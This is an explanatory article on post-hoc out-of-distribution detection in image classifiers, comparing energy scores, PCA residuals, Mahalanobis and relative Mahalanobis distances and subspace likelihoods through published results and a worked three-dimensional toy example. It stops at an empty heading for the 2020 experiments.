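# Low-rank features and out-of-distribution detection: subspace likelihoods, projection residuals and logits

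## Features, subspaces and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier labels every input. A network trained on ten kinds of object gives one of those ten labels even to an image of something else. A detector computes a score for each input, where a higher score means the input is more likely OOD, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

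Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained network without changing its weights. They work mainly with the feature, the vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Features of familiar inputs fill only a few of the available directions, which suggests measuring how typical a new input's feature is within the subspace spanned by those directions and how far it lies outside that subspace. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) computed both in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) combined the distance outside the subspace with the classifier's outputs in *ViM*.

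### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection because a detector that accepts every input is nearly always right when OOD inputs are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, therefore used the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores above a randomly drawn ID input, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

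The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently because AUROC takes every threshold into account, not just this one.

Both depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on Wall Street Journal text and scored it by its softmax confidence (defined below). The AUROC was 80% against words from tweets, but only 61% against words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. Researchers call inputs similar to the training data near-OOD and plainly different inputs far-OOD. These labels depend on the training set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) grouped image sets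 by measured distance, and the same photographs of house numbers fell in the middle group for one training set and the far group for another.

### Logits, softmax and the energy term

Write z for the feature and C for the number of classes. The final linear layer multiplies z by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which gives one raw output per class, the logits: ℓ = Wz + b. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

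pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The oldest baseline takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. This value is an unreliable measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, so ranking inputs by this probability still helped separate digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%.

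Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this overconfidence is partly due to the networks' structure. ReLU networks, the common kind that sets negative activations to zero, are piecewise linear. When almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

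Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the top probability with a quantity that keeps the overall size of the logits. The energy term is

log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)

and it lies slightly above the largest logit. (Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign and a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) The energy term is high for inputs to which the classifier responds strongly, so a detector uses its negative as the score. Its relation to softmax is exact: the log of the top probability equals the largest logit minus the energy term. Softmax thus cancels the common level of the logits, which is often where the difference lies. Liu and colleagues show one familiar photograph and one picture of a house number for which a network gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy terms were 11.19 and 7.11.

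Switching from softmax to energy scores cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% across six OOD test sets, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The gain was smaller on images of textures, where FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. The training loss alone does not guarantee this alignment, because adding the same constant to every logit of an input raises its energy term by that constant without changing its softmax probabilities or loss. The case for the energy term therefore rests mostly on experiments, and their results vary by network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the top softmax probability worked best on a ResNet-50d, the energy term on a MobileNetV3, and the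 largest logit alone on a Swin Transformer. *TriScore* (2026) identifies a further weakness. Some classes receive larger logits than others on all ID data, so a raw energy term mixes evidence about the input with a bias towards certain classes.

### Principal components and the residual

Principal component analysis (PCA) can find the directions along which ID features vary most. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, explains it with the example of a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras. Each camera records two numbers at each moment, six in total, although the ball only moves back and forth along one line. PCA recovers that line from the six-dimensional data.

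1. Compute the mean μ of the ID training features and subtract it from each of them.
2. Form the covariance matrix, the average of (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over the training features. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions v that it stretches without turning, and their eigenvalues λ, the factors by which it stretches them. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, and each λ is the variance of the features along its v.
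4. Sort the directions by eigenvalue and keep the first k as the columns of a matrix P. A common rule picks the smallest k whose eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 99.5%.

The k directions span the principal subspace. Any centred feature then splits into two parts:

z − μ = PPᵀ(z − μ) + r

The first part is the projection onto the subspace. The second, r, is the residual. Because r is at right angles to every column of P, Pythagoras' theorem applies:

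‖z − μ‖² = ‖PPᵀ(z − μ)‖² + ‖r‖²

The residual norm ‖r‖ is also the error from rebuilding the feature z as μ + PPᵀ(z − μ), using only its k coordinates inside the subspace. Ndiour and colleagues call this the feature reconstruction error. They describe position inside the subspace and distance from it as complementary, because an OOD feature can lie far from the subspace and still project onto a region where ID features are common. Scoring the position inside the subspace requires choosing a distance measure, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation in the ID data.

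PCA assumes, as Shlens states, that directions with large variance hold the structure of interest and the rest is noise. OOD detection partly reverses this assumption. A direction along which ID features vary little does little to separate ID classes, but for the same reason a large deviation along it suggests that an input is OOD.

### Why classifier features are nearly low-rank

Ndiour and colleagues measured the dimensionality of features in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer nearest the output that they examined, the features have 512 dimensions, but the matrix of training features had rank 85, and 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance. They write that these 29 directions contain 99.5% of the "information", which is an overstatement because the remaining 0.5% of the variance may be what separates an OOD input from an ID one. In two layers further from the output, 99.5% of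 the variance was spread over most of the directions (239 of 256 in one layer and 463 of 512 in the other).

The final linear layer partly explains the low rank of the features. It computes C logits, which depend on at most C directions of the feature space. The other directions form the layer's null space, and moving a feature along them changes no logit. With 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions. The training loss depends only on the logits, so it does not directly encourage features to vary in the null space. It does not prevent that variation either, so the number of classes alone cannot explain the low rank.

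The rest comes from neural collapse, a change late in training that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They tracked three network architectures on seven image datasets after training error reached zero, while the loss was still falling. The features of each class converged towards their mean. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean, with the angles between them equal and as wide as possible. The final layer's weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the classifier came to pick the class with the nearest mean.

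At full collapse, the only remaining variation is between C points. Measured from their common mean, these points sum to zero, so they span only C − 1 directions, or nine for CIFAR-10. Ndiour and colleagues did not measure collapse, but the 29 directions they found would fit a network well on its way to full collapse.

Real networks only approximate neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual and begins before training error reaches zero. Collapse is also clearer on training data than on new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whose test features fail to collapse. New ID inputs are therefore likely to lie further from the subspace than the training inputs did, which is a good reason to set the detector's threshold on held-out ID data.

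### A running example

A toy classifier with three-dimensional features is small enough to score by hand. It has two equally frequent classes, with mean features (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0). Within each class, the three coordinates vary independently, with variances 1, 4 and 0.04. The logits are z₁ and −z₁, with no bias, so they depend only on the first coordinate.

The overall mean is zero. Papyan and colleagues recall that total covariance is the sum of between-class and within-class covariance, so the first coordinate has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The variances of the other two remain 4 and 0.04. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so the principal directions are the coordinate axes and the eigenvalues are 10, 4 and 0.04. The first k = 2 directions retain 14 / 14.04, or 99.7%, of the variance. The principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and the residual norm is the absolute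 value of the third.

The null space, by contrast, contains the second and third coordinates. The second coordinate varies a good deal among ID inputs but has no effect on the logits, so the directions in which features vary need not be the ones the classifier uses.

The toy network is partly collapsed. Its two class means have equal length and point in opposite directions, and its weight vectors line up with them, but the features within each class are still spread out. The usual measure of that spread comes from Papyan and colleagues. As restated in *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023), it is the trace of the within-class covariance times the pseudoinverse of the between-class covariance, divided by C. Here that is (1/9)/2, about 0.06. The variance of 4 along the second coordinate does not affect the result because the class means do not differ there. A network can therefore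 look well collapsed by this measure and still have features that vary widely in directions that matter to a subspace detector.

Four test points cover the cases of interest.

| Point | Feature | Role | Top softmax probability | Energy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0.1) | ordinary ID | 0.998 | 3.00 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 2) | OOD, outside the plane | 0.998 | 3.00 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | OOD, inside the plane, between the classes | 0.599 | 0.71 |
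| 4 | (6, 2, 0.3) | ID, strong response | more than 0.999 | 6.00 |

Point 4 is an unusual ID input, three standard deviations beyond its class mean in the first coordinate. The example includes it because some detectors penalise features simply for being long. Point 2 splits into (3, 1, 0) inside the plane and (0, 0, 2) outside it, and the squared lengths of these parts, 10 and 4, add up to the squared length of the point, 14. Point 2 has the same projection as point 1, but its third coordinate is ten standard deviations from the mean.

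The energy term is log(exp(z₁) + exp(−z₁)). If each class follows a normal distribution, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs falls at an energy term of about 1.42, and the detector rejects point 3 but accepts point 2. Points 1 and 2 both have z₁ = 3, and the third coordinate does not affect the logits, so they have the same energy term and no function of the logits can separate them.

Wang and colleagues observed the same failure on a BiT network, a large ResNet variant trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. For detecting pictures of textures, the energy term reached an AUROC of 81.09%, while the residual norm, computed from the same network's features, reached 97.66%.

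## Mahalanobis distance and the directions with little variance

Unlike the logits, the Mahalanobis distance separates point 2 of the running example from point 1, because it accounts for how little ID inputs vary along the third coordinate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and it remains a common baseline. Later researchers have disagreed about which directions of the feature space make the detector work.

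### Distance to the nearest class

The detector models the features of each class as a normal distribution. The classes have different means but share one covariance matrix.

1. Compute the mean feature μ_c of each class c.
2. Subtract from every training feature the mean of its own class, and average (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs. The result is the within-class covariance Σ.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

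M(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Apart from a constant, M(z) is minus twice the log of the feature's probability density under the nearest class. (Lee and colleagues use −M(z) as a confidence score.)

The argument for this model is its link to softmax. If the features in each class follow a normal distribution with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities as a softmax over linear functions of z, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c. The quadratic term zᵀΣ⁻¹z cancels because it is the same for every class. An ordinary softmax classifier therefore has the same form as this model. But such a classifier can also work on features that are far from normal, so its success doesn't show that the features fit the model. The Mahalanobis distance can detect inputs that softmax misses because it keeps the quadratic term, which grows as a feature moves away from all the classes at once.

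One test used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for the top softmax probability. The AUROC rose to 99.14% with two additions. The first shifts each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance before scoring it, and the second computes distances at several layers and adds them using learned weights.

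These additions need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. When they tuned on adversarial examples instead (ID images altered to fool the classifier), the AUROC fell to 95.5%. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) reports a much larger drop for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. On photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset, a detector tuned on LSUN had an AUROC of 98.2%, but one tuned on SVHN had only 43.4%, which is worse than guessing. The plain distance on the last layer's features has no settings to tune.

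### The distance as a sum over directions

Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of Σ and λ₁, λ₂, … its eigenvalues, in descending order. Write yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(z − μ_c) for the feature's coordinate along uᵢ, measured from the nearest class mean. The squared distance is then a plain sum:

M(z) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Among ID inputs, yᵢ² averages λᵢ, so each term yᵢ²/λᵢ in the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1, however small the variance in its direction. In a 512-dimensional feature space, the 503 directions with the least variance therefore contribute about 98% of a typical ID input's squared distance, even if the other nine hold most of the variance.

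Dividing by the variance also magnifies deviations in low-variance directions. In the running example, Σ has variances 1, 4 and 0.04 along the three coordinates. A deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance along the second coordinate and 100 along the third.

| Point | Role | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
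| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 100.25 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 7.84 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 8.15 |
| 4 | ID, strong response | 9 | 1 | 2.25 | 12.25 |

If the classes follow normal distributions, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies at about 7.8. The detector then rejects point 2 by a wide margin and point 3 narrowly. It also wrongly rejects point 4, which the energy term ranks as the most familiar of the four.

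The formula fails when an eigenvalue is zero. *Igeood* (2022) observes that the covariance matrix is often not full rank, so implementations use a pseudo-inverse, which omits the directions with zero variance. A direction with a tiny variance then gets an enormous weight, while one with no variance gets none, even though any movement along it would be unlike the training data. In the ResNet-18 features that Ndiour and colleagues measured, which had rank 85 in 512 dimensions, a pseudo-inverse would ignore at least 427 directions.

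### Evidence for the low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi questioned the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. A classifier computes its logits as inner products, which compare features largely by angle, so each class tends to spread outwards from the origin along its own line. One covariance matrix cannot describe classes that stretch in different directions. They showed this mismatch in a digit classifier with two-dimensional features. They hypothesised that the Mahalanobis detector still works so well because its signal comes from the many directions that matter little for classification.

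They tested it with a partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the terms yᵢ²/λᵢ for only some of the directions. They also tried a marginal distance, which ignores the class labels and fits one normal distribution to all the training features:

M₀(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and Σ₀ is the total covariance. The network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data.

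| Score | Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Distance to the nearest class | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Distance to the nearest class | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Marginal distance, no labels | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Marginal distance, no labels | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | all 512 | 89.33% |

Removing the nine directions with the most variance cost nothing, and using them alone did worse than the Euclidean distance.

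The same directions were of little use for classification. A logistic regression on the first nine principal components classified CIFAR-10 with 94.1% accuracy, as good as with all 512. With components 10 to 512 it reached 20.5%, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi ran PCA for this test without subtracting the class means, so the comparable detection result is the marginal one, 93.94%. They call their choice of nine arbitrary, but ten class means also span nine directions, which makes the classification result less surprising.

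This may also explain why dropping the labels did not hurt detection. The marginal and class-wise distances differ mainly in the directions that separate the class means. If there are nine such directions out of 512, the two scores share almost all of their terms.

However, this agreement depends on the OOD data. In the running example, the total variances are 10, 4 and 0.04, and the marginal distance gives the four points scores of 1.40, 101.15, 0.32 and 6.85. Point 2 is as easy to detect as before, but point 3 now has the most typical score of all, because the overall mean lies in the empty space between the classes. Point 4 is accepted because its score is below the 95% threshold of about 7.1.

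Point 3 also has the shortest feature of the four. Mueller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that even the class-wise distance can depend strongly on feature length and miss OOD inputs with short features. Scaling all features to the same length before fitting the model reduced the problem.

If the distance and the logits respond to different directions, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a detector that refines the softmax probability, to the multi-layer version of the marginal distance. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the detector tuned on SVHN, this raised the AUROC for LSUN scenes from 88.1% to 96.9%. On the CIFAR-100 network, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4%, so whether the combination helps depends on its tuning. ViM later combined the same two kinds of evidence without needing OOD examples.

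How useful the low-variance directions are also depends on how a network learned its features. Prototypical networks learn to classify by Euclidean distance to class means. One test used two datasets of handwritten characters, Omniglot as ID and EMNIST as OOD. Euclidean distance scored 84.71% on a prototypical network, compared with 80.34% for the marginal Mahalanobis distance. On an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, Euclidean distance scored 47.48%, which is below chance, and the marginal distance scored 80.65%.

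### Evidence against them, and the relative distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite pattern on a harder task. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, which contains the same kind of small photographs but different classes. OOD inputs were clearly further away than ID inputs in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups had similar average distances in the remaining directions, so those directions added only noise, and the full distance reached an AUROC of just 74.98%.

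Partial distances confirmed this. As Ren and colleagues added directions in order of decreasing variance, the AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% at 76 directions and then declined. When they removed directions in the same order, the AUROC fell. The marginal distance, which had matched the class-wise distance on SVHN, had an AUROC of 52.88%, close to chance.

A simulation in the same paper shows how noise can hide a strong signal. The data have 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two ID classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, and the OOD inputs are centred on −3 and 3. All groups have the same distribution in the other 1,023 dimensions. In the first dimension, an OOD input is typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the squared distance of an ID input averages 1,024 and has a standard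 deviation of √(2 × 1,024), or about 45. A gap of 64 between two distributions this wide implies an AUROC of about 83%, and Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%.

The same arithmetic shows how low-variance directions could have helped on SVHN. Suppose the OOD variance is a fifth larger than the ID variance in each of 503 independent directions. Each direction alone would be of little use, but together they would raise the average squared distance by about 100, which is about three times its standard deviation of 32 among ID inputs. A strong signal in only one direction, however, gets lost in the variation of the others.

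To remove the noise, Ren and colleagues subtract the marginal distance from the class-wise one:

R(z) = M(z) − M₀(z)

R is called the relative Mahalanobis distance. Up to an additive constant, it is twice the log of the ratio between a point's likelihood under a model of all the training data and its likelihood under the nearest class. In a direction where all class means coincide, the within-class variance equals the total variance, so both distances contain the same term, which cancels in R. The method doesn't require choosing how many directions to keep. On the simulated data, the relative distance separated the groups perfectly. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC to 81.08%, though the top softmax probability already reached 80.14%.

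The cancellation has a price that the running example makes plain. The second and third coordinates drop out completely, leaving

R(z) = (|z₁| − 3)² − z₁²/10

The relative distance gives the four points scores of −0.90, −0.90, 7.84 and 5.40, with a 95% threshold of about 2.8. It detects point 3 more clearly than the class-wise distance did, but it gives points 1 and 2 the same score because, like the logits, it ignores every direction that does not separate the classes. It still rejects point 4.

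Ren and colleagues also found that the benefit of the relative distance depends on training. For a Vision Transformer (ViT) pre-trained on other images, the relative distance improved detection of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 67.19% to 79.91%. After they fine-tuned the same network on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance did better, with 94.42% against 93.09%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not discriminate between classes. On bacterial DNA sequences, however, the relative distance did better even after fine-tuning, with 72.04% against 55.87%.

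### Whether near-OOD and far-OOD explain the difference

The kind of OOD data may explain why the two findings differ. House numbers look unlike anything in CIFAR-10, so their features may deviate along many directions in which ID features barely vary. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images look broadly similar and differ mainly in what they depict, so their features may differ only along the directions that encode classes. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction.

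But the two experiments also differ in network and training data, and results vary even within near-OOD detection. The marginal distance scored 52.88% with CIFAR-100 as the training data and 83.81% when the two datasets were swapped. The number of classes may explain part of this gap. A hundred class means can span 99 directions, so ignoring the labels distorts many more terms of the sum than it does with ten classes.

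Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) ran a broader test in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, comparing large pre-trained vision networks with ImageNet as the ID data throughout. They measured FPR95 using only the K directions with the most variance or only the K with the least. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset did best with mainly its low-variance directions. The OOD data alone therefore cannot determine which directions are most useful for detection. A large average gap between ID and OOD inputs in many directions also did not guarantee good detection.

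Results from Janiak and colleagues also suggest that the relative distance is not a general correction for near-OOD data. Benchmarks classify two image collections, NINCO and SSB-hard, as near-OOD for ImageNet. Across the 22 networks that Janiak and colleagues list, the relative distance lowered FPR95 on NINCO for 17 but raised it on SSB-hard for 17, although many of the changes were small.

Whether a network was fine-tuned better predicts the benefit of the relative distance. For the ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, the relative distance cut the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 53.2% to 39.8%. For the version fine-tuned on ImageNet, it raised the average slightly, from 35.7% to 37.6%. This agrees with what Ren and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, is one exception here too: its average rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

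However, the ImageNet-21k ViT is hard to reconcile with their explanation. It gained a great deal from the relative distance, even though its low-variance directions were its most useful ones, not its noisiest. The relative distance may have helped because it cancels the contribution of any direction in which the class means coincide, even one with a large variance, like the second coordinate of the running example. High-variance directions and class-separating ones were hard to tell apart in the CIFAR experiments.

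Janiak and colleagues propose measuring the number of directions in which ID features vary within a small neighbourhood and how steeply the within-class eigenvalues fall on a logarithmic scale. Across existing networks, Mahalanobis detectors tended to perform better when the product of these two measurements was lower. This correlation could help in choosing a network, but it does not show which directions to keep in a given one.

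Recent detectors still treat the low-variance directions in opposite ways. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, treat them as noise and keep only enough directions to hold 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, depending on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. They tested this on three CLIP-type networks, which learn from images paired with captions. For each network and each of four ID datasets, they averaged the results separately over near-OOD and far-OOD data. The truncated distance beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 averages. It helped on far-OOD data as well, which is further evidence against a simple division by type of OOD input.

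*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) gives the low-variance directions more weight. It trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the features of medical images, and applies a Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. On microscope images of cells, the ratio of OOD to ID average squared error was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead of the plain length of the errors raised the average AUROC from 81.56% to 86.01%. The analysis of directions used a far-OOD dataset, and the compared detectors that work directly on features were already almost perfect on far-OOD cell images, so the 1.64 ratio is weak evidence about harder cases.

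Both groups used MIDOG, a collection of cell images, as one of their ID datasets, so the choice of data does not fully explain their disagreement. They used different networks, and Di Salvo and colleagues weighted reconstruction errors instead of features. The amount of training data may also matter, because the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to estimate. If an estimate is too low, new ID inputs look anomalous in the directions that the distance weights most.

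## Ndiour et al.: likelihood inside the subspace, error outside it

The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions whose variances are smallest and hardest to estimate. Ndiour and colleagues at Intel Labs avoided this in their 2020 paper by reducing the features to a subspace and fitting a probability distribution only inside it. They used the part that the reduction discards as a separate score.

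### Why the dimension has to come down first

The log density of a d-dimensional feature under a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ is

log p(z) = −½ [(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + log det Σ + d log 2π]

If Σ has an eigenvalue of zero, it has no inverse and log det Σ is minus infinity, so the density does not exist. Ndiour and colleagues found that the matrix of training features lacked full rank at all three layers they examined in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Layer 0 is nearest the output, and higher-numbered layers are closer to the input.

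| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dimension | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| Rank of the training features | 85 | 255 | 478 |
| Directions holding 99.5% of the variance | 29 | 239 | 463 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the low rank at layer 0 does not come from a lack of data. Data is scarce, however, when each class gets its own covariance matrix. That matrix has 131,328 distinct entries in 512 dimensions, but 435 in 29 dimensions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has rank at most 499.

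The case for reduction is much weaker at layer 2, where the variance is spread over most directions. Even at layer 0, a class may vary very little along some of the directions kept after reduction, and those directions still get the largest weights.

### Likelihood inside the subspace

The first score takes four steps.

1. Collect the training features at one layer and fit PCA to them.
2. Replace each feature by its k coordinates inside the subspace, t = Pᵀ(z − μ).
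3. For each class c, compute the mean m_c and the covariance S_c of its coordinates.
4. For a new input, compute the log density of t under each class and keep the highest:

L(z) = max_c log N(t; m_c, S_c)

Here N(t; m, S) is the normal density with mean m and covariance S. A low L suggests an OOD input, so the detector uses −L as its score.

This model gives each class its own covariance S_c, whereas the Mahalanobis detector of the previous section uses one covariance for all classes. The term log det S_c therefore affects the score. A compact class has a higher density near its mean than a spread-out class, but its density falls off faster.

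Ndiour and colleagues checked the shared-covariance assumption on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits from the first four classes of MNIST. They gave its penultimate layer only three dimensions so they could plot the features. The features of one class spread mainly along one axis, unlike those of the others, so a single covariance could not describe all four classes.

A single normal distribution may also be too simple for a class. The method therefore allows a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several normal densities. Expectation-maximisation fits it by alternating between two steps: estimating how likely each feature is to belong to each component, and refitting the components accordingly. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) chooses the number of components:

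BIC = p log n − 2 log L̂

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of training features and L̂ the highest likelihood the mixture can reach. The lowest BIC wins, so an extra component must improve the fit enough to justify its parameters.

### Error outside it

The second score measures what the reduction loses. Write T for the map into the subspace and T† for the map back. The feature reconstruction error is

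FRE(z) = ‖z − T†(T(z))‖

With PCA, this is the residual norm ‖r‖ from the first section.

In the running example, the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, where both classes have variances of 1 and 4. Because their covariances are equal, −2L is the squared distance to the nearest class plus a constant, so the distance alone gives the same ranking.

| Point | Role | Squared distance inside the plane | Reconstruction error |
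|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 7.90 | 0.1 |
| 4 | ID, strong response | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| 95% threshold | | about 6.0 | about 0.39 |

The likelihood misses point 2, which has the same projection as point 1. The error misses point 3, which is as close to the plane as point 1. The likelihood also wrongly rejects point 4, which the error accepts.

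Ndiour and colleagues left combining the two scores to future work. One simple way to combine them is to reject an input if either score is too high. The scores are independent in this example, so with each threshold set to accept 97.5% of ID inputs, the rule still accepts about 95% of them. The thresholds rise to about 7.4 and 0.45, and the rule detects both OOD points.

A sum is another option. If the features vary equally, with variance σ², along every direction outside the subspace, then up to a constant, −2 times the log density of the whole feature is

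(t − m_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (t − m_c) + log det S_c + ‖r‖² / σ²

This is the model behind probabilistic PCA. In the running example σ² is 0.04, and the sum equals the full Mahalanobis distance apart from a constant. In a network with hundreds of discarded directions the two differ, because the sum uses one variance for all of them instead of dividing by a separate estimate for each, which may be unreliable.

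### One subspace for all classes, or one for each

A global PCA fits one subspace to the training features of all classes, so it needs no labels. It suits datasets with many classes and few images in each. A per-class PCA fits a separate mean and subspace to each class, which can describe the features more closely when classes vary in different directions. The error of a new input is then its distance to the nearest of these subspaces.

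The running example shows the difference when each class keeps only its direction of greatest variance, the second coordinate. Each subspace is then a line through a class mean, and the four errors are 0.1, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0. Point 3 now has a large error because neither line passes near the gap between the classes. A global subspace covers that gap because the difference between class means is a source of variance.

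The threshold in this version is about 1.97, because ordinary variation along the first coordinate now counts as error. The detector finds point 3, barely finds point 2, and rejects point 4. A smaller subspace thus makes the error sensitive to more kinds of deviation, including harmless ones.

### Kernel PCA and the pre-image problem

PCA can only find flat subspaces. If the ID features lie on a circle in a plane, they vary equally in both directions, so PCA keeps both. The centre of the circle then has zero reconstruction error, even though no ID feature lies near it.

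Mapping the points into a higher-dimensional space can solve this. One such map sends (a, b) to (a², b², √2·ab). The ID points lie on the circle, where a² + b² = 1, so they all map to points in one plane. The centre maps to (0, 0, 0), which is about 0.71 from that plane, so PCA in the new space can distinguish it from the ID points.

Kernel PCA does this without ever computing the mapped coordinates. PCA can work from the inner products between points alone, and here the inner product of two mapped points u and v is simply (uᵀv)². A function that returns such inner products is a kernel. Ndiour and colleagues used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions:

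κ(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

The setting γ controls how quickly the similarity of two features fades with distance. The method then works as follows.

1. Fill an n × n matrix with the kernel values between all pairs of training features, and centre it so that the mapped features average to zero.
2. Find the k leading eigenvectors of this matrix and scale them so that each describes a direction of length one in the mapped space.
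3. Compute each coordinate of a new feature as a weighted sum of its centred kernel values with the training features, using the entries of one eigenvector as weights.

The likelihood score can use these coordinates as before. The reconstruction error is harder to compute because the projection must be mapped back to the original feature space. In the circle example, the projection of the mapped centre onto the plane is (½, ½, 0). No point (a, b) maps there, because a² = b² = ½ would make the third coordinate about ±0.71, not 0. The best approximations are the points at a distance of 0.71 from the origin, all equally good.

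This is the pre-image problem. An exact pre-image of the projection usually does not exist, and the closest approximation may not be unique, so the error depends partly on how the detector searches for an approximation. Ndiour and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Mika and others for methods. For the RBF kernel, a standard method starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces that guess with a weighted average of the training features.

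Kernel PCA also takes more computation than linear PCA. For the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, the kernel matrix has 25 million entries, and scoring a new input requires comparing it with all 5,000 images. Linear PCA requires only two matrix multiplications, one for the projection and one to reverse it.

### The 2020 experiments

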